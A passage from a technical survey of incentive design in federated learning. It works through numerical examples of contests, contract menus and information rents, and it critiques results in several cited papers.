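where $\omega_i$ measures how close the client's model stays to the shared one and $c_i$ is its cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau_i = \gamma\omega_i/2c_i$, so a client doubles its passes when the factor doubles. The server gains $\gamma(\omega_i + \tau_i)$ from the client and loses $t\gamma^2$. With the client's response substituted for $\tau_i$, the server's best factor for a single client is

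$$\gamma^* = \frac{\omega_i c_i}{2t c_i - \omega_i}$$

The client needs only its own cost to work out its response. The server needs the client's cost too, because $c_i$ appears in the formula for $\gamma^*$.

In this game, one client's passes do not change another's reward, so clients have no reason to care about each other's costs. They would if they competed for the same money.

### Splitting a fixed pool

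A common rule is to set aside a pool $R$ and split it in proportion to contributions. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed such contests in 1980. If two clients contribute $s_1$ and $s_2$, client $i$ gets

$$R\,\frac{s_i}{s_1+s_2} - c_i s_i$$

A client adds to its contribution until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. With $j$ for the rival, this condition is

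$$\frac{R\,s_j}{(s_1+s_2)^2} = c_i$$

Multiplying both sides by $s_i$ shows that what client $i$ spends on training, $c_i s_i$, equals the pool times its own share times its rival's share. That product is the same for both clients, so they spend the same amount, and a client with half the cost contributes twice as much. Solving the two conditions together gives

$$s_1 + s_2 = \frac{R}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad s_i = \frac{R\,c_j}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

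As an illustration, let the pool be 9 and let each client's unit cost be 1 or 2 with equal odds. If both clients know both costs, the outcomes are:

| | Contributions | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both low-cost** | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| **One of each** | 2 (low-cost) and 1 (high-cost) | 3 | 4 (low-cost) and 1 (high-cost) |
| **Both high-cost** | 1.125 and 1.125 | 2.25 | 2.25 and 2.25 |

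Two low-cost clients earn no more than two high-cost ones, because either pair splits the same pool equally and spends half of it competing. The whole benefit of the lower costs goes to the server as extra data.

### When a client does not know its rival's cost

Now let each client know only its own cost, with the equal odds as the common prior. Write $x$ for the contribution of a low-cost client and $y$ for that of a high-cost client. Either kind faces a rival that contributes $x$ half the time and $y$ the other half, so the two conditions become

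$$9\left[\frac12\cdot\frac{x}{(2x)^2} + \frac12\cdot\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}\right] = 1, \qquad 9\left[\frac12\cdot\frac{x}{(x+y)^2} + \frac12\cdot\frac{y}{(2y)^2}\right] = 2$$

Multiply the condition for the low-cost client by $x$ and the one for the high-cost client by $y$. Both left-hand sides turn into the same expression:

$$9\left[\frac18 + \frac12\cdot\frac{xy}{(x+y)^2}\right]$$

The right-hand sides are $x$ and $2y$, so $x = 2y$. The fraction $xy/(x+y)^2$ is then $2/9$, so the Bayesian Nash equilibrium is $x = 9(1/8 + 1/9) = 2.125$ and $y = 1.0625$.

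These contributions equal the averages from the case with known costs, where a low-cost client contributes 2.25 or 2 depending on its rival, and a high-cost client 1 or 1.125. Average payoffs are also the same, at 3.125 for a low-cost client and 1.625 for a high-cost one. Hiding costs changes only the outcomes of particular pairings. For example, two low-cost clients supply 4.25 in total instead of 4.5, because neither is sure that it faces a low-cost rival.

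### Unequal odds and a third client

The exact match depends on the equal odds. With equal odds, both kinds of client have the same chance of meeting a rival of their own kind, so they spend the same amount, just as they do when costs are known. With any other odds, one kind is more likely to face an even contest, and the two kinds no longer spend the same. The equations have to be solved numerically, and the entries for known costs below are averages over the possible rivals:

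| Chance that a client is low-cost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-cost contribution, costs known** | 2.05 | 2.125 | 2.20 |
| **Low-cost contribution, costs hidden** | 2.08 | 2.125 | 2.19 |
| **High-cost contribution, costs known** | 1.100 | 1.0625 | 1.025 |
| **High-cost contribution, costs hidden** | 1.104 | 1.0625 | 1.000 |
| **Low-cost payoff, costs known** | 3.65 | 3.125 | 2.60 |
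| **Low-cost payoff, costs hidden** | 3.52 | 3.125 | 2.65 |
| **High-cost payoff, costs known** | 2.00 | 1.625 | 1.25 |
| **High-cost payoff, costs hidden** | 2.02 | 1.625 | 1.16 |

When clients don't know each other's costs and most are low-cost, a high-cost client expects its rivals to contribute more, so it contributes less. Contests between unlike clients become more lopsided, which gives both sides less reason to contribute. If most clients are high-cost, a low-cost client contributes less, which makes these contests closer and raises total contributions slightly. In both cases, the average total the server receives changes by less than 1 percent. Clients' payoffs change more. Where 80 percent of clients are low-cost, not knowing others' costs lowers a high-cost client's payoff by about 7 percent.

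The match also requires exactly two clients, because with more, some may drop out. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that, with known costs and three players who value the prize equally, a player abstains if its unit cost exceeds the sum of the other two. Its best contribution is also zero when its cost equals that sum, so with a reward pool of 9, a client with cost 2 contributes nothing against two rivals with cost 1. It contributes 0.72 against one rival of each cost and 1 against two rivals with cost 2. Each rival is equally likely to have either cost, so the client contributes 0.61 on average when costs are known. If costs are hidden, it cannot tell when both rivals have low costs, and it contributes 0.77 every time. Low-cost clients contribute almost the same as before, so the expected total rises from 4.16 to 4.37, which gives the server 5 percent more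 data.

Formulas for the total contribution need care for the same reason. *A Service-Oriented Adaptive Hierarchical Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) gives the total for $M$ clients as $(M-1)R$ divided by the sum of their unit costs, which holds only if every client contributes. With a reward pool of $R = 9$ and unit costs of 1, 1 and 4, the formula gives 3, but this total includes a contribution of −1 from the client with cost 4. That client actually contributes nothing, and the other two supply a total of 4.5.

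According to *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests* (Luo, Kanhere and colleagues, 2017), contests with a fixed prize and hidden costs generally have no equilibrium that can be written as a formula, so earlier researchers had to compute it numerically. The paper avoids this problem by letting the prize depend on the winner's contribution. With the best such prize, the equilibrium has a simple formula and a player's contribution doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. In the paper's simulations, the organiser's profit was 250 percent higher than with the best fixed prize.

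Backward induction also requires the clients' game to have a single equilibrium, since otherwise the server cannot predict their response. For contests with hidden costs or valuations, *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* notes that little work has been done on whether the equilibrium is unique. The timing of clients' contributions matters too. Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, compared simultaneous and sequential contests under public and private information, and concluded that a designer should favour a sequential contest with private information. A server could run one by collecting contributions in turn and publishing each before the next client decides.

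### What the server loses

So far the pool has been fixed, and only the clients lacked information. The server's own ignorance matters when it chooses the pool. Suppose that a total contribution of $S$ is worth $12\sqrt{S}$ to the server. If it knows both costs, it can work backwards from $S = R/(c_1+c_2)$ and maximise

$$12\sqrt{\frac{R}{c_1+c_2}} - R$$

The best pool is $36/(c_1+c_2)$, which is 18 for two low-cost clients, 12 for a mixed pair and 9 for two high-cost clients. With this value function, the server's net gain equals the pool, so it averages 12.75 when each client is equally likely to have a low or high cost.

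If only each client knows its own cost, the server has to announce one pool for all three cases. The best pool is 12.57, and the average net gain is again equal to the pool. Not knowing the costs therefore lowers the server's gain by only 1.4 percent. The pool does not have to match the costs exactly, because low-cost clients contribute more of their own accord.

But a server that knows the costs does not need a pool. Suppose one client can supply any amount at a constant unit cost. If either client is low-cost, the server can order 36 units from that client for 36, for a net gain of $72 - 36 = 36$. If both are high-cost, it can order 9 units from one of them for 18 and gain 18. Its average gain is 31.5, far more than with the pool, because it pays no more than the client's cost.

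A server that doesn't know the costs can make the same offer to each client in turn. Its best single offer is still 36 for 36 units. A high-cost client refuses, since the work would cost it 72, so the server gains 36 with probability 0.75, or 27 on average. Not knowing the costs now reduces its gain by 14 percent. The server still does better than with the pool, and it could recover part of the loss by offering a menu of options.

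The example favours tailored offers because it lets one client do all the work. If the server needs data from many clients, it cannot pick only the cheapest one.

### A comparison in a full design: IMFL-AIGC

*IMFL-AIGC* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves one design both for a server that knows every client's unit cost and data quality and for a server that knows only how these are distributed. Both servers know how many examples each client has. A client with too few examples of some classes can fill the gaps by buying generated images, the AI-generated content (AIGC) of the title.

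The server announces the number of training rounds and a reward rate $r$. In each round, a client with $d_k$ examples gets

$$r\,d_k\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda_k$ measures how far its data departs from the overall mix of classes and $\lambda$ is the largest departure that the server tolerates. The client then stays out, trains on its own data, or buys generated images and earns the higher reward that better data brings. Its choice changes only when $r$ crosses certain thresholds, which depend on its cost and data quality. Other clients' choices do not affect its reward, so it makes no difference whether clients know each other's costs.

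The server chooses the rate $r$ to minimise a weighted sum of a theoretical bound on the model's error and the total payments to clients. If it knows every client's cost and quality, it needs to try only the thresholds as values of $r$, because raising the rate between two thresholds increases the payments without changing any client's choice. Otherwise, it averages over the possible costs and qualities, and adds a large penalty for the case where nobody joins.

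To compare the two servers, Huang and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 100 clients with 30 examples each. Unit costs were uniform between 0 and 0.1, $\lambda_k$ was uniform between 0 and 3, and a generated image cost 0.8. They ran each setting ten times and reported the average reward rates:

| Number of clients | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Server knows each client** | 0.3910 | 0.2705 | 0.0209 | 0.0154 | 0.0272 |
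| **Server knows only the distributions** | 0.6238 | 0.0812 | 0.0395 | 0.0280 | 0.0218 |

They plotted the difference in the server's cost but did not give its values. The difference shrinks as the group grows beyond 20 clients. It is smallest at 10 clients, where the uninformed server sets its rate just high enough for clients to use generated images. Those images reduce the harm from bad data, so the server has less need to know which clients have it.

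Huang and colleagues conclude that an uninformed server tends to raise the reward when there are few candidates. In their averages, however, the uninformed server pays a higher rate with 10, 50 and 75 clients and a lower one with 20 and 100.

The uninformed server's rates make sense given how many clients would join. Under these distributions, a client joins with probability $r/0.2$ when the rate is below 0.1. The rates for 20, 50, 75 and 100 clients should therefore attract about 8, 10, 10.5 and 11 participants. The chance that nobody joins is between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100,000 in each case. The server seems to set its rate to attract a roughly constant number of participants, and that number probably depends a good deal on the size of the penalty for an empty round.

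The comparison probably understates the value of information, because both servers pay a uniform rate. A server that knows every client's thresholds could pay each one just enough to join, but Huang and colleagues do not allow this. The saving of up to 53 percent in their abstract is relative to a scheme that ignores data quality, so it does not measure the value of information.

### What recent designs assume the server knows

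Many recent papers assume the server knows the clients' payoffs when they derive its best reward. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), the server sets a payment and the fraction of old data that clients keep, and the clients then decide how much fresh data to collect. In *FEDBUD* (2026), the server sets payments, and the clients choose how much data to use and how much privacy to give up. Both papers first solve for the clients' best responses, then use them to find the server's best choice.

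In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), the server uses a pool to reward clients for data and for reliable alarms about tampering with the shared model. Each client's share depends on its batch size multiplied by its scores for data quality and alarm accuracy. To set the pool, the server calculates the equilibrium among all candidates, removes the slowest participant, and repeats until fewer than two remain. It then finds the best pool for each group and keeps the cheapest result. Each equilibrium depends on every client's unit cost, so the server needs all these costs at the start.

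Xie and colleagues suggest that clients may report information such as their resources and privacy budgets, but clients may have a reason to lie. Suppose the server in the two-client example asks for the costs and sets the pool at 36 divided by the sum of the reported costs. Two honest high-cost clients compete for 9 and earn 2.25 each. If one claims to be low-cost, the pool rises to 12 and each earns 3. If both do, the pool is 18 and each earns 4.5, while the server's net gain falls from 9 to 7.5. Clients gain here by understating their costs because the server offers a larger pool when it thinks their costs are low.

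A server that guesses a client's cost can also set a factor far from the best one. In the game of Javaherian and colleagues, let $t = 21$, $\omega_i = 0.8$ and $c_i = 0.02$. The best factor is then 0.4, and the client makes 8 passes. If the server estimates the cost at 0.025 instead, it sets the factor at 0.08, and the client makes 1.6 passes. These numbers are deliberately close to the point where $2tc_i = \omega_i$ and the formula breaks down. The error matters much less in later rounds. Below that point, the formula gives a negative factor. Javaherian and colleagues state that the server's payoff is concave for every $\gamma$, but this holds only if $2tc_i > \omega_i$, so the server needs to know the cost even to tell whether the formula applies.

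Some servers avoid the assumption by adjusting the reward by trial and error, with reinforcement learning. Others ask for costs and design the payments so that honesty pays. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, take the second route for privacy costs. Each client adds noise to its updates, and the less noise it adds, the more privacy it loses and the more compensation it needs. Clients report how much they mind, and the server knows only the distribution of this sensitivity. It chooses which clients to use, and how often, as if each client cost more than it really does:

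$$v_k = c_k + \frac{F_k(c_k)}{f_k(c_k)}$$

Here $c_k$ is the client's sensitivity, $F_k$ is the probability of a sensitivity no higher than $c_k$, and $f_k$ is the corresponding density. The added term reflects the extra reward needed to get honest reports.

Xu and colleagues compared this server with one that knows every client's sensitivity and pays clients only their true costs. In a test with CIFAR-10 images spread evenly over 100 clients, the informed server paid 417.6 for a model with 77.7 percent accuracy, while the uninformed server paid 590.5 for one with 77.4 percent. On the most uneven split, the uninformed server's model was more accurate, at 50.1 percent against 44.3 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the privacy noise.

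Hidden sensitivities thus raised the total payment by 41 percent, almost entirely because of the assumed distribution. Sensitivities were uniform between 0 and 1, so $F_k/f_k$ equals $c_k$, and the server acts as if each client's cost were twice its true value. At this level of spending, the server uses all clients about equally, and its best total payment grows with the square root of their costs. Doubling the costs therefore multiplies the payment by $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which is the ratio of 590.5 to 417.6. If the server knew that all sensitivities lay between 0.5 and 1, it would add only $c_k - 0.5$ to each client's cost, and the increase would be smaller.

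## Contract menus for clients whose costs the server does not know

When clients have different costs, a single offer is too low for some and too generous for others. The server can instead publish a contract menu, a list of options that each pair a required contribution with a reward, and let each client choose. Economists call this screening, because each client reveals its type by the option it picks. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe such contracts as the most common approach in federated learning with a central server. The rewards below are money, though a server can also reward clients with models of different accuracy.

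### Offering the known-cost deals to a client whose cost is hidden

In an invented example, a server buys data from one client. It values $s$ units at $8\sqrt{s}$, and the client's unit cost $c$ is 1 or 2 with equal odds. If the server knows the cost, it pays exactly $c$ per unit and buys until the next unit is worth no more than it costs:

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{s}} = c, \qquad s = \frac{16}{c^2}$$

It therefore buys 16 units from a low-cost client for 16, or 4 units from a high-cost client for 8, and the client makes no profit in either case. The server gains $32 - 16 = 16$ in the first case and $16 - 8 = 8$ in the second, so it expects to gain 12.

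Now suppose that only the client knows its cost, and the server offers both deals. A high-cost client takes the 4 units for 8. A low-cost client takes the same deal, as in the earlier example with batches of images, because it makes 4 on that deal and nothing on the one meant for it. The server therefore gets 4 units for 8 from either type of client, and its gain falls to 8.

The server can restore IC by paying 20 for 16 units, which gives a low-cost client an information rent of 4. Here and below, a client indifferent between two deals takes the one meant for it, which a tiny extra payment would ensure. The server gains 12 from a low-cost client and 8 from a high-cost one, or 10 on average.

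A low-cost client's rent depends on how much the server asks of high-cost clients. Each unit in the high-cost deal pays 2 and would cost a low-cost client only 1, so it adds 1 to the rent. The server can cut the rent by buying less from high-cost clients.

### The best menu

Let the server ask $s_L$ units of a low-cost client and $s_H$ of a high-cost client. It pays the high-cost client $2s_H$, which just covers its cost. It has to pay the low-cost client $s_L + s_H$, its cost plus the rent. The expected gain is

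$$\tfrac12\left(8\sqrt{s_L} - s_L - s_H\right) + \tfrac12\left(8\sqrt{s_H} - 2s_H\right)$$

The terms in $s_L$ are the same as when the server knows the cost, so the best amount is still 16. The terms in $s_H$ add up to $\tfrac12(8\sqrt{s_H} - 3s_H)$, so the server should buy from a high-cost client as if its unit cost were 3. It then buys $16/9 \approx 1.78$ units instead of the 4 it would buy if it knew the cost.

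| | Cost known | Same deals, cost hidden | Same amounts, higher pay | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-cost client supplies** | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **and receives** | 16 | 8 | 20 | 17.78 |
| **High-cost client supplies** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| **and receives** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.56 |
| **Low-cost client's profit** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.78 |
| **Server's expected gain** | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10.67 |

The high-cost client has no interest in the larger deal, since 16 units would cost it 32.

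With this client, the server can do as well with a menu as with any scheme that uses more stages or questions. Under any such scheme, each type ends up supplying some amount for some payment. If the server listed those pairs as a menu, each type would pick its own, because it could have obtained the other pair in the original scheme by acting like the other type and chose not to. Economists call this the revelation principle.

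### Who loses

When the server does not know the client's cost, its expected gain falls by 1.33. Of this, 0.89 goes to the client, which earns the rent of 1.78 half the time. The remaining 0.44 is lost, because a high-cost client no longer supplies 2.22 units that are worth more to the server than they cost to provide. The high-cost client makes no profit in either case, so it is worse off only if it also uses the model, which is now trained on less data.

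The best menu changes with the odds:

| Chance that the client is low-cost | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Units asked of a high-cost client** | 3.16 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| **Low-cost client's rent** | 3.16 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| **Server's expected gain, cost known** | 9.60 | 12.00 | 14.40 |
| **Server's expected gain, cost hidden** | 8.89 | 10.67 | 13.33 |

A low-cost client earns the most when few other clients have low costs. When low-cost clients are common, the server gives up most of the high-cost clients' data to avoid paying information rent to so many low-cost clients.

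The server may even drop the high-cost type. Suppose that each participating client also costs the server a fixed amount for communication. A high-cost client is worth including if this amount is below 8 when the server knows clients' costs, but only if it is below 2.67 when costs are hidden and a client has a 0.8 chance of being low-cost. Between these two limits, hidden information leads the server to exclude a client whose data is worth more than it costs.

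A menu is fairly robust to mistakes about the chance that a client is low-cost. If the server designs for a chance of 0.5 and the true chance is 0.8, each type still picks its own deal, because a client compares deals using only its own cost. The server's expected gain is 12.80, compared with 13.33 from a menu designed for 0.8. A mistake about the costs is worse. If the chance is 0.5 as assumed but the high-cost client's unit cost is 2.1 instead of 2, its deal pays 3.56 for work that costs 3.73. The client stays out, and the server's expected gain drops from 10.67 to 7.11.

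The example also assumes that both types get nothing if they refuse. Holmstrom (2016) remarks in *Lecture Slides*, for a course at MIT, that equal outside options are rarely realistic. In federated learning, a client that can gather data cheaply can also train a better model alone. If a low-cost client could get 4 by training alone, the server would have to pay it 20 for 16 units even if it knew the client's cost. The original amounts would then satisfy IC as well, and the server would lose nothing more by not knowing the cost.

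### More than two types

The same logic extends to any number of types. As Holmstrom shows, when higher-cost types have higher marginal costs at every amount, only the highest-cost participating type earns zero profit. Each other type is indifferent between its own deal and the next costlier type's deal, and strictly prefers its own to the rest. Compared with the case where costs are known, the lowest-cost type supplies the same amount and every other type supplies less.

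With unit costs $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots$ and amounts $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the cheapest payments that achieve this are

$$r_i = \theta_i s_i + \sum_{j>i} (\theta_j - \theta_{j-1})\, s_j$$

The sum is type $i$'s rent, which grows with the amounts asked of all the types above it. For example, let the unit cost be 1, 2 or 3 with equal odds, and keep the value at $8\sqrt{s}$. The server buys as if the costs were 1, 3 and 5:

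| Unit cost | Units, cost known | Units, cost hidden | Payment, cost hidden | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16 | 16 | 18.42 | 2.42 |
| **2** | 4 | 1.78 | 4.20 | 0.64 |
| **3** | 1.78 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0 |

The server's expected gain is 8.18, against 9.78 with known costs. The loss is 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for two types.

The server need only check that no client prefers the deal meant for a neighbouring cost type, provided clients with higher costs are assigned less work. If the extra pay for choosing the middle deal over the smallest covers the extra work for a client with unit cost 2, it more than covers it for a client with unit cost 1. So if the client with unit cost 1 has no reason to switch to the middle deal, it has no reason to switch to the smallest.

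Sometimes the formula breaks this order. Suppose the three costs have probabilities of 0.48, 0.04 and 0.48. The server would then buy from the middle type as if its cost were 14, and from the highest-cost type as if its cost were about 4.1. It would ask the middle type for 0.08 units and the highest-cost type for 0.96, and it would pay the middle type 1.12. The highest-cost type would take the middle type's deal, since it would make 0.88 from that deal and nothing from its own. Holmstrom's remedy is to smooth out the part of the schedule that is in the wrong order, which here means giving both types the same deal.

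Designers of federated learning menus often solve an easier version of the problem first and then check the incentive constraints between neighbouring types, as in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (2025). There, a client's payoff is its reward multiplied by its type parameter $\theta$, minus its costs. The printed incentive compatibility (IC) condition has a small error. When type $k$ considers type $j$'s contract, the formula multiplies the reward by $\theta_j$, but it should use $\theta_k$ because the client's type stays the same.

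An early menu for federated learning shows how rents arise when the type is data quality. In Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, a phone with better data needs fewer passes over it. The server pays phones to run their processors faster, and the energy for a pass grows with the square of the speed. Every type gets a deal, and a phone with better data earns a rent equal to the energy it would save if it took the deal of the type below, plus that type's own rent. (The paper's simplified problem sets every type's profit to zero, which contradicts the rewards it then derives. Only the lowest type's profit should be zero.)

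In Kang and colleagues' model, the server's profit is the sum of separate profits from each phone, so the server needs to know only the expected number of phones of each type to choose the best menu. If clients' data goes into one pool, the expected numbers are no longer enough.

### Clients that differ in cost and speed

Clients often differ in more than one respect. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) models $N$ clients whose data is interchangeable. Each client privately knows its cost $\theta$ per example and the time $t$ it needs to send an update.

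The server sets a time limit per round and a menu of data amounts and rewards. A client that misses the limit gets no reward. Since the total training time $T$ is fixed, a longer limit means fewer rounds. The server minimises a weighted sum of the model's expected error and its total payments, with weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The error falls with the square root of the total number of examples used in training, and with the number of rounds.

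If the server uses only clients of type $(\theta, t)$, pays their costs and buys the best amount of data, its total cost is

$$G(\theta, t) = \gamma_1\frac{t}{T} + 1.89\,\gamma_1^{2/3}\gamma_2^{1/3}\,\theta^{1/3}$$

The first term is the error caused by having few rounds. The second combines the payments with the error caused by limited data, which is twice as large as the payments. The second term grows only with the cube root of $\theta$ because the server buys less data when it is expensive.

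Ding and colleagues use $G$ to reduce the two characteristics to one score, and the type with the lowest score is the server's favourite. Their simulation has five types, each making up a fifth of the clients. With their parameters, $G$ is about 675 times the sum of $\theta^{1/3}$ and $t$:

| Type | $\theta^{1/3}$ | $t$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| **B** | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
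| **C** | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| **D** | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| **E** | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

A server that knows every client's type should buy only from its preferred type, here type A. If it used two types, each round would last as long as the slower type needs, and the average cost per example would lie between the two types' costs. Buying everything from the cheaper type would lower the average cost without lengthening the rounds, so a mixture is never better.

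### Knowing how many clients there are of each type

Ding and colleagues call information "weakly incomplete" when the server knows how many clients there are of each type but not each client's type. They prove that the server can then achieve the same result as if it knew every client's type.

The server sets the time limit at 1.5 and offers one contract, which pays type A's unit cost of about 17.6 per example. Type B clients have a lower cost, 9.3 per example, but they need 4 units of time and would miss the limit, as would types D and E. Type C clients are fast enough but refuse because their cost is about 358 per example. Only type A clients accept, and they make no profit.

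This works for any parameter values. Any other type that meets the favourite's time limit must have a higher unit cost, because otherwise its score would be at least as low as the favourite's and it would not be less preferred. It will therefore turn the deal down. No client earns a rent, because the menu contains no deal for a higher-cost type that a lower-cost type could take instead.

The server does need to know how many type A clients there are, because it has to divide the total amount of data it wants by the number of clients who will accept.

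The screening example has the same feature. If the server faces two clients and knows that exactly one is low-cost, it can offer both a payment of 16 for 16 units. The low-cost client accepts, and the server gains 16, as much as if it knew which client was low-cost. With only one client, it can't be sure that its offer will be accepted.

### Knowing only the odds

If the server knows only the total number of clients, $N$, and the probability of each type, which Ding and colleagues call "strongly incomplete" information, a contract designed for its preferred type may attract no clients. If each client has probability $p$ of being that type, the chance that none of them is that type is $(1-p)^N$, or 11 percent with ten clients and $p = 0.2$. In their simulation, the server's cost when it gets no data is 62 on the table's scale, about fifteen times its cost with type A.

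Because the exact optimum is hard to compute, the proposed "two-part uniform" contract offers a single deal to a chosen group of types and nothing to the others. The time limit has to suit the slowest type in the group, and the reward has to cover the highest cost. A group containing A and B, for instance, gets B's time limit and A's price. Type B clients then earn rents again, about 8.3 per example.

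On the table's scale, their formulas imply that with ten clients, a deal for type A alone has an expected cost of about 10.5, because the server risks getting no data. A deal for A and B costs about 7.1. With 25 clients, a deal for type A alone is enough and costs about 4.4, close to the 4.1 for a server that knows the types.

Part of the gap would remain even if the server could see every client's type, because ten random clients sometimes include no type A and the server would have to use another type. With this information, its expected cost would be about 4.3. Lack of information raises that to 7.1, an increase of more than 60 percent.

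Ding and colleagues bound how much more this contract costs than the complete-information ideal for the same group of types. The lower bound is the probability of getting no data times the extra loss that would result, so it shrinks quickly as $N$ grows. The upper bound also falls, but only to a constant equal to a few percent of the part of the cost that depends on $\theta$. They prove separately that the true gap goes to zero with the best choice of group, so the constant comes from looseness in the bound.

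The best group may not consist of the types with the best scores. With three clients, the simulated server chooses A, B, D and E and leaves out C, although C has a better score than D or E. The choice depends on the group's worst cost and worst delay. With E in the group, these are 5.6 and 8.5, which add up to 14.1. With C in place of E, they would be 7.1 and 7.5, which add up to 14.6.

In the simulation, the cost was up to 73.72 percent lower than under a uniform contract. The uniform contract accepts every client, with the delay of type E and the cost of type C, so its total is $8.5 + 7.1 = 15.6$, compared with 4.1 for type A. The saving therefore measures how much the server gains by choosing its clients, and its size depends entirely on the five invented types. In a test that trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, the saving was up to 45.69 percent with 10 local updates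 per round and 37.37 percent with 50.

### What the no-loss result depends on

A server that knows how many clients of each type there are does as well as it would under complete information, even if it doesn't know each client's type, because it wants to recruit only one type. If something makes it want to recruit a second type, it may again have to pay information rents.

When a client's unit cost rises with the amount of work, both low-cost and high-cost clients can be worth using, because each client's first units cost little. Suppose the server has one client of each type and values each unit of data at 6. Supplying $s$ units costs the low-cost client $s^2/2$ and the high-cost client $s^2$. If the server knows these costs, it buys 6 units from the low-cost client and 3 from the high-cost client, and gains 27. If it doesn't know which client is which and offers a menu, the low-cost client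 could take the deal meant for the high-cost client. The server therefore cuts that deal to 2 units and pays the low-cost client a rent of 2 above its cost, which reduces the server's gain to 24.

Limited data has the same effect even if unit costs are constant. Suppose the total is again worth $8\sqrt{S}$, and two clients with unit costs of 1 and 2 hold one unit each. A server that knows each client's cost pays 3 for both units and gains 8.31. A server that doesn't know has to offer 2 to each client and gains 7.31. Ding and colleagues avoid this effect by assuming that a client can supply any amount at the same unit cost.

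The assumption that clients' data is interchangeable also matters. If the two clients' data covers different cases, the server wants both. In the extreme case, each client's data is worth $8\sqrt{s}$ regardless of what the other supplies, so the server is in effect running the first example twice. With one low-cost and one high-cost client, the server then gets a total of 24 when it knows each client's cost and 21.33 when it knows only that there is one of each. According to Tu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues reached the same conclusion in later work on clients with different data, finding that the server may choose more than one type and that not knowing each client's type generally raises its cost.

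Luo, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* that, on CIFAR-10 under incomplete information, the later design's server cost was up to 33.62 percent below that of an auction, 36.17 percent below the best uniform contract and 37.01 percent below a Stackelberg scheme. These comparisons are again with rival schemes, so they do not show how much a fully informed server would save.

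Where rents do return, a server that knows exactly how many clients of each type there are can also make each client's deal depend on the others' choices, which an ordinary menu does not do. In the example with rising costs, it could offer the original deals and cancel both if the two clients choose the same one. The low-cost client would gain nothing by posing as high-cost, since the high-cost client would choose the same deal. A token payment would then be enough to make the low-cost client choose its own deal, and the server would gain almost the full 27. But if the server had miscounted and both clients were high-cost, it would cancel the deals of two honest clients.

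The result also requires the server to see how much data each client uses. Ding and colleagues justify this by noting that the server uses these amounts as weights when it averages the updates. But the clients report the weights themselves, as in ordinary federated averaging.

### Paying more for early training

Some experiments suggest that neural networks have critical learning periods, early stages of training in which poor data does damage that later training can't repair. None of these menus account for this, because an example is worth the same whenever a client supplies it. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a menu called R3T ("Right Reward Right Time") that pays clients more for taking part early.

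Each deal specifies an effort $e$, a joining round $t$ and a base salary $r$. On top of the salary, a client with capability $\theta$ gets a bonus $\theta\, h(t)\, e$. During the critical period $h(t)$ is $1 + \vartheta/\ln(2t)$, with $\vartheta$ setting the size of the early bonus, so it is highest in the first round and declines slowly. Afterwards it is 1. The server detects the critical period from changes in the size of the clients' gradients. A client's payoff is

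$$\theta\, h(t)\, e - \tfrac{\delta}{2} e^2 - (\beta - 1)\, r$$

where $\delta$ measures the cost of effort. The last term has a negative sign because Nguyen and colleagues set the time cost of joining at $\beta$ times the salary, with $\beta$ above 1. In their simulations $\beta$ is 3, so every unit of salary leaves the client 2 worse off. The salary therefore works like an entry fee. Deals with an earlier start and a better bonus come with a higher one, which only more capable clients find worth accepting.

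The client's optimal effort is $\theta h(t)/\delta$. If the server knows the clients' types, it leaves every client with zero payoff. If it does not, only the least capable type gets zero payoff, and each other type is indifferent between its own contract and the one for the next less capable type. The server searches through the possible joining rounds for the best menu.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated ten clients under a budget per round and compared the server's total payoff when it knows the types with its payoff when it knows only their distribution:

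| Budget per round | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Types known** | 266 | 375 |
| **Types hidden** | 311 | 312 |

Not knowing the clients' types lowers the server's payoff by about 17 percent at the higher budget but raises it at the lower one. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, with the lower budget, a server that knows the types spends greedily on the most capable clients and runs out of money, so fewer clients take part.

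A server that knows clients' types and maximises its payoff cannot do worse than an uninformed server, because it could ignore what it knows and offer the same menu. The error seems to be in the theorem for known types, which raises each salary until the client's payoff is zero. In the model, a higher salary makes both the server and the client worse off, so an informed server should set it to zero. The salaries use up the budget, which matters most when the budget is small. The 17 percent gap at the higher budget is therefore also an unreliable measure of the value of information.

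The comparisons with other schemes don't have this problem, since the server lacks the same information in all of them. With hidden types, R3T gave the server a payoff up to about 7.2 percent higher than a contract that ignores timing, and 23.1 percent higher than a fixed price per unit of effort.

Another experiment trained image models with ten clients over 81 rounds. R3T approached its final accuracy in about 20 rounds, while ordinary federated learning with an incentive scheme that ignores timing took about 61. This supports the claim that good data helps most when it comes early, but the experiment assumes that clients respond to the menu as the theory predicts, so it does not test whether real clients would accept the deals.

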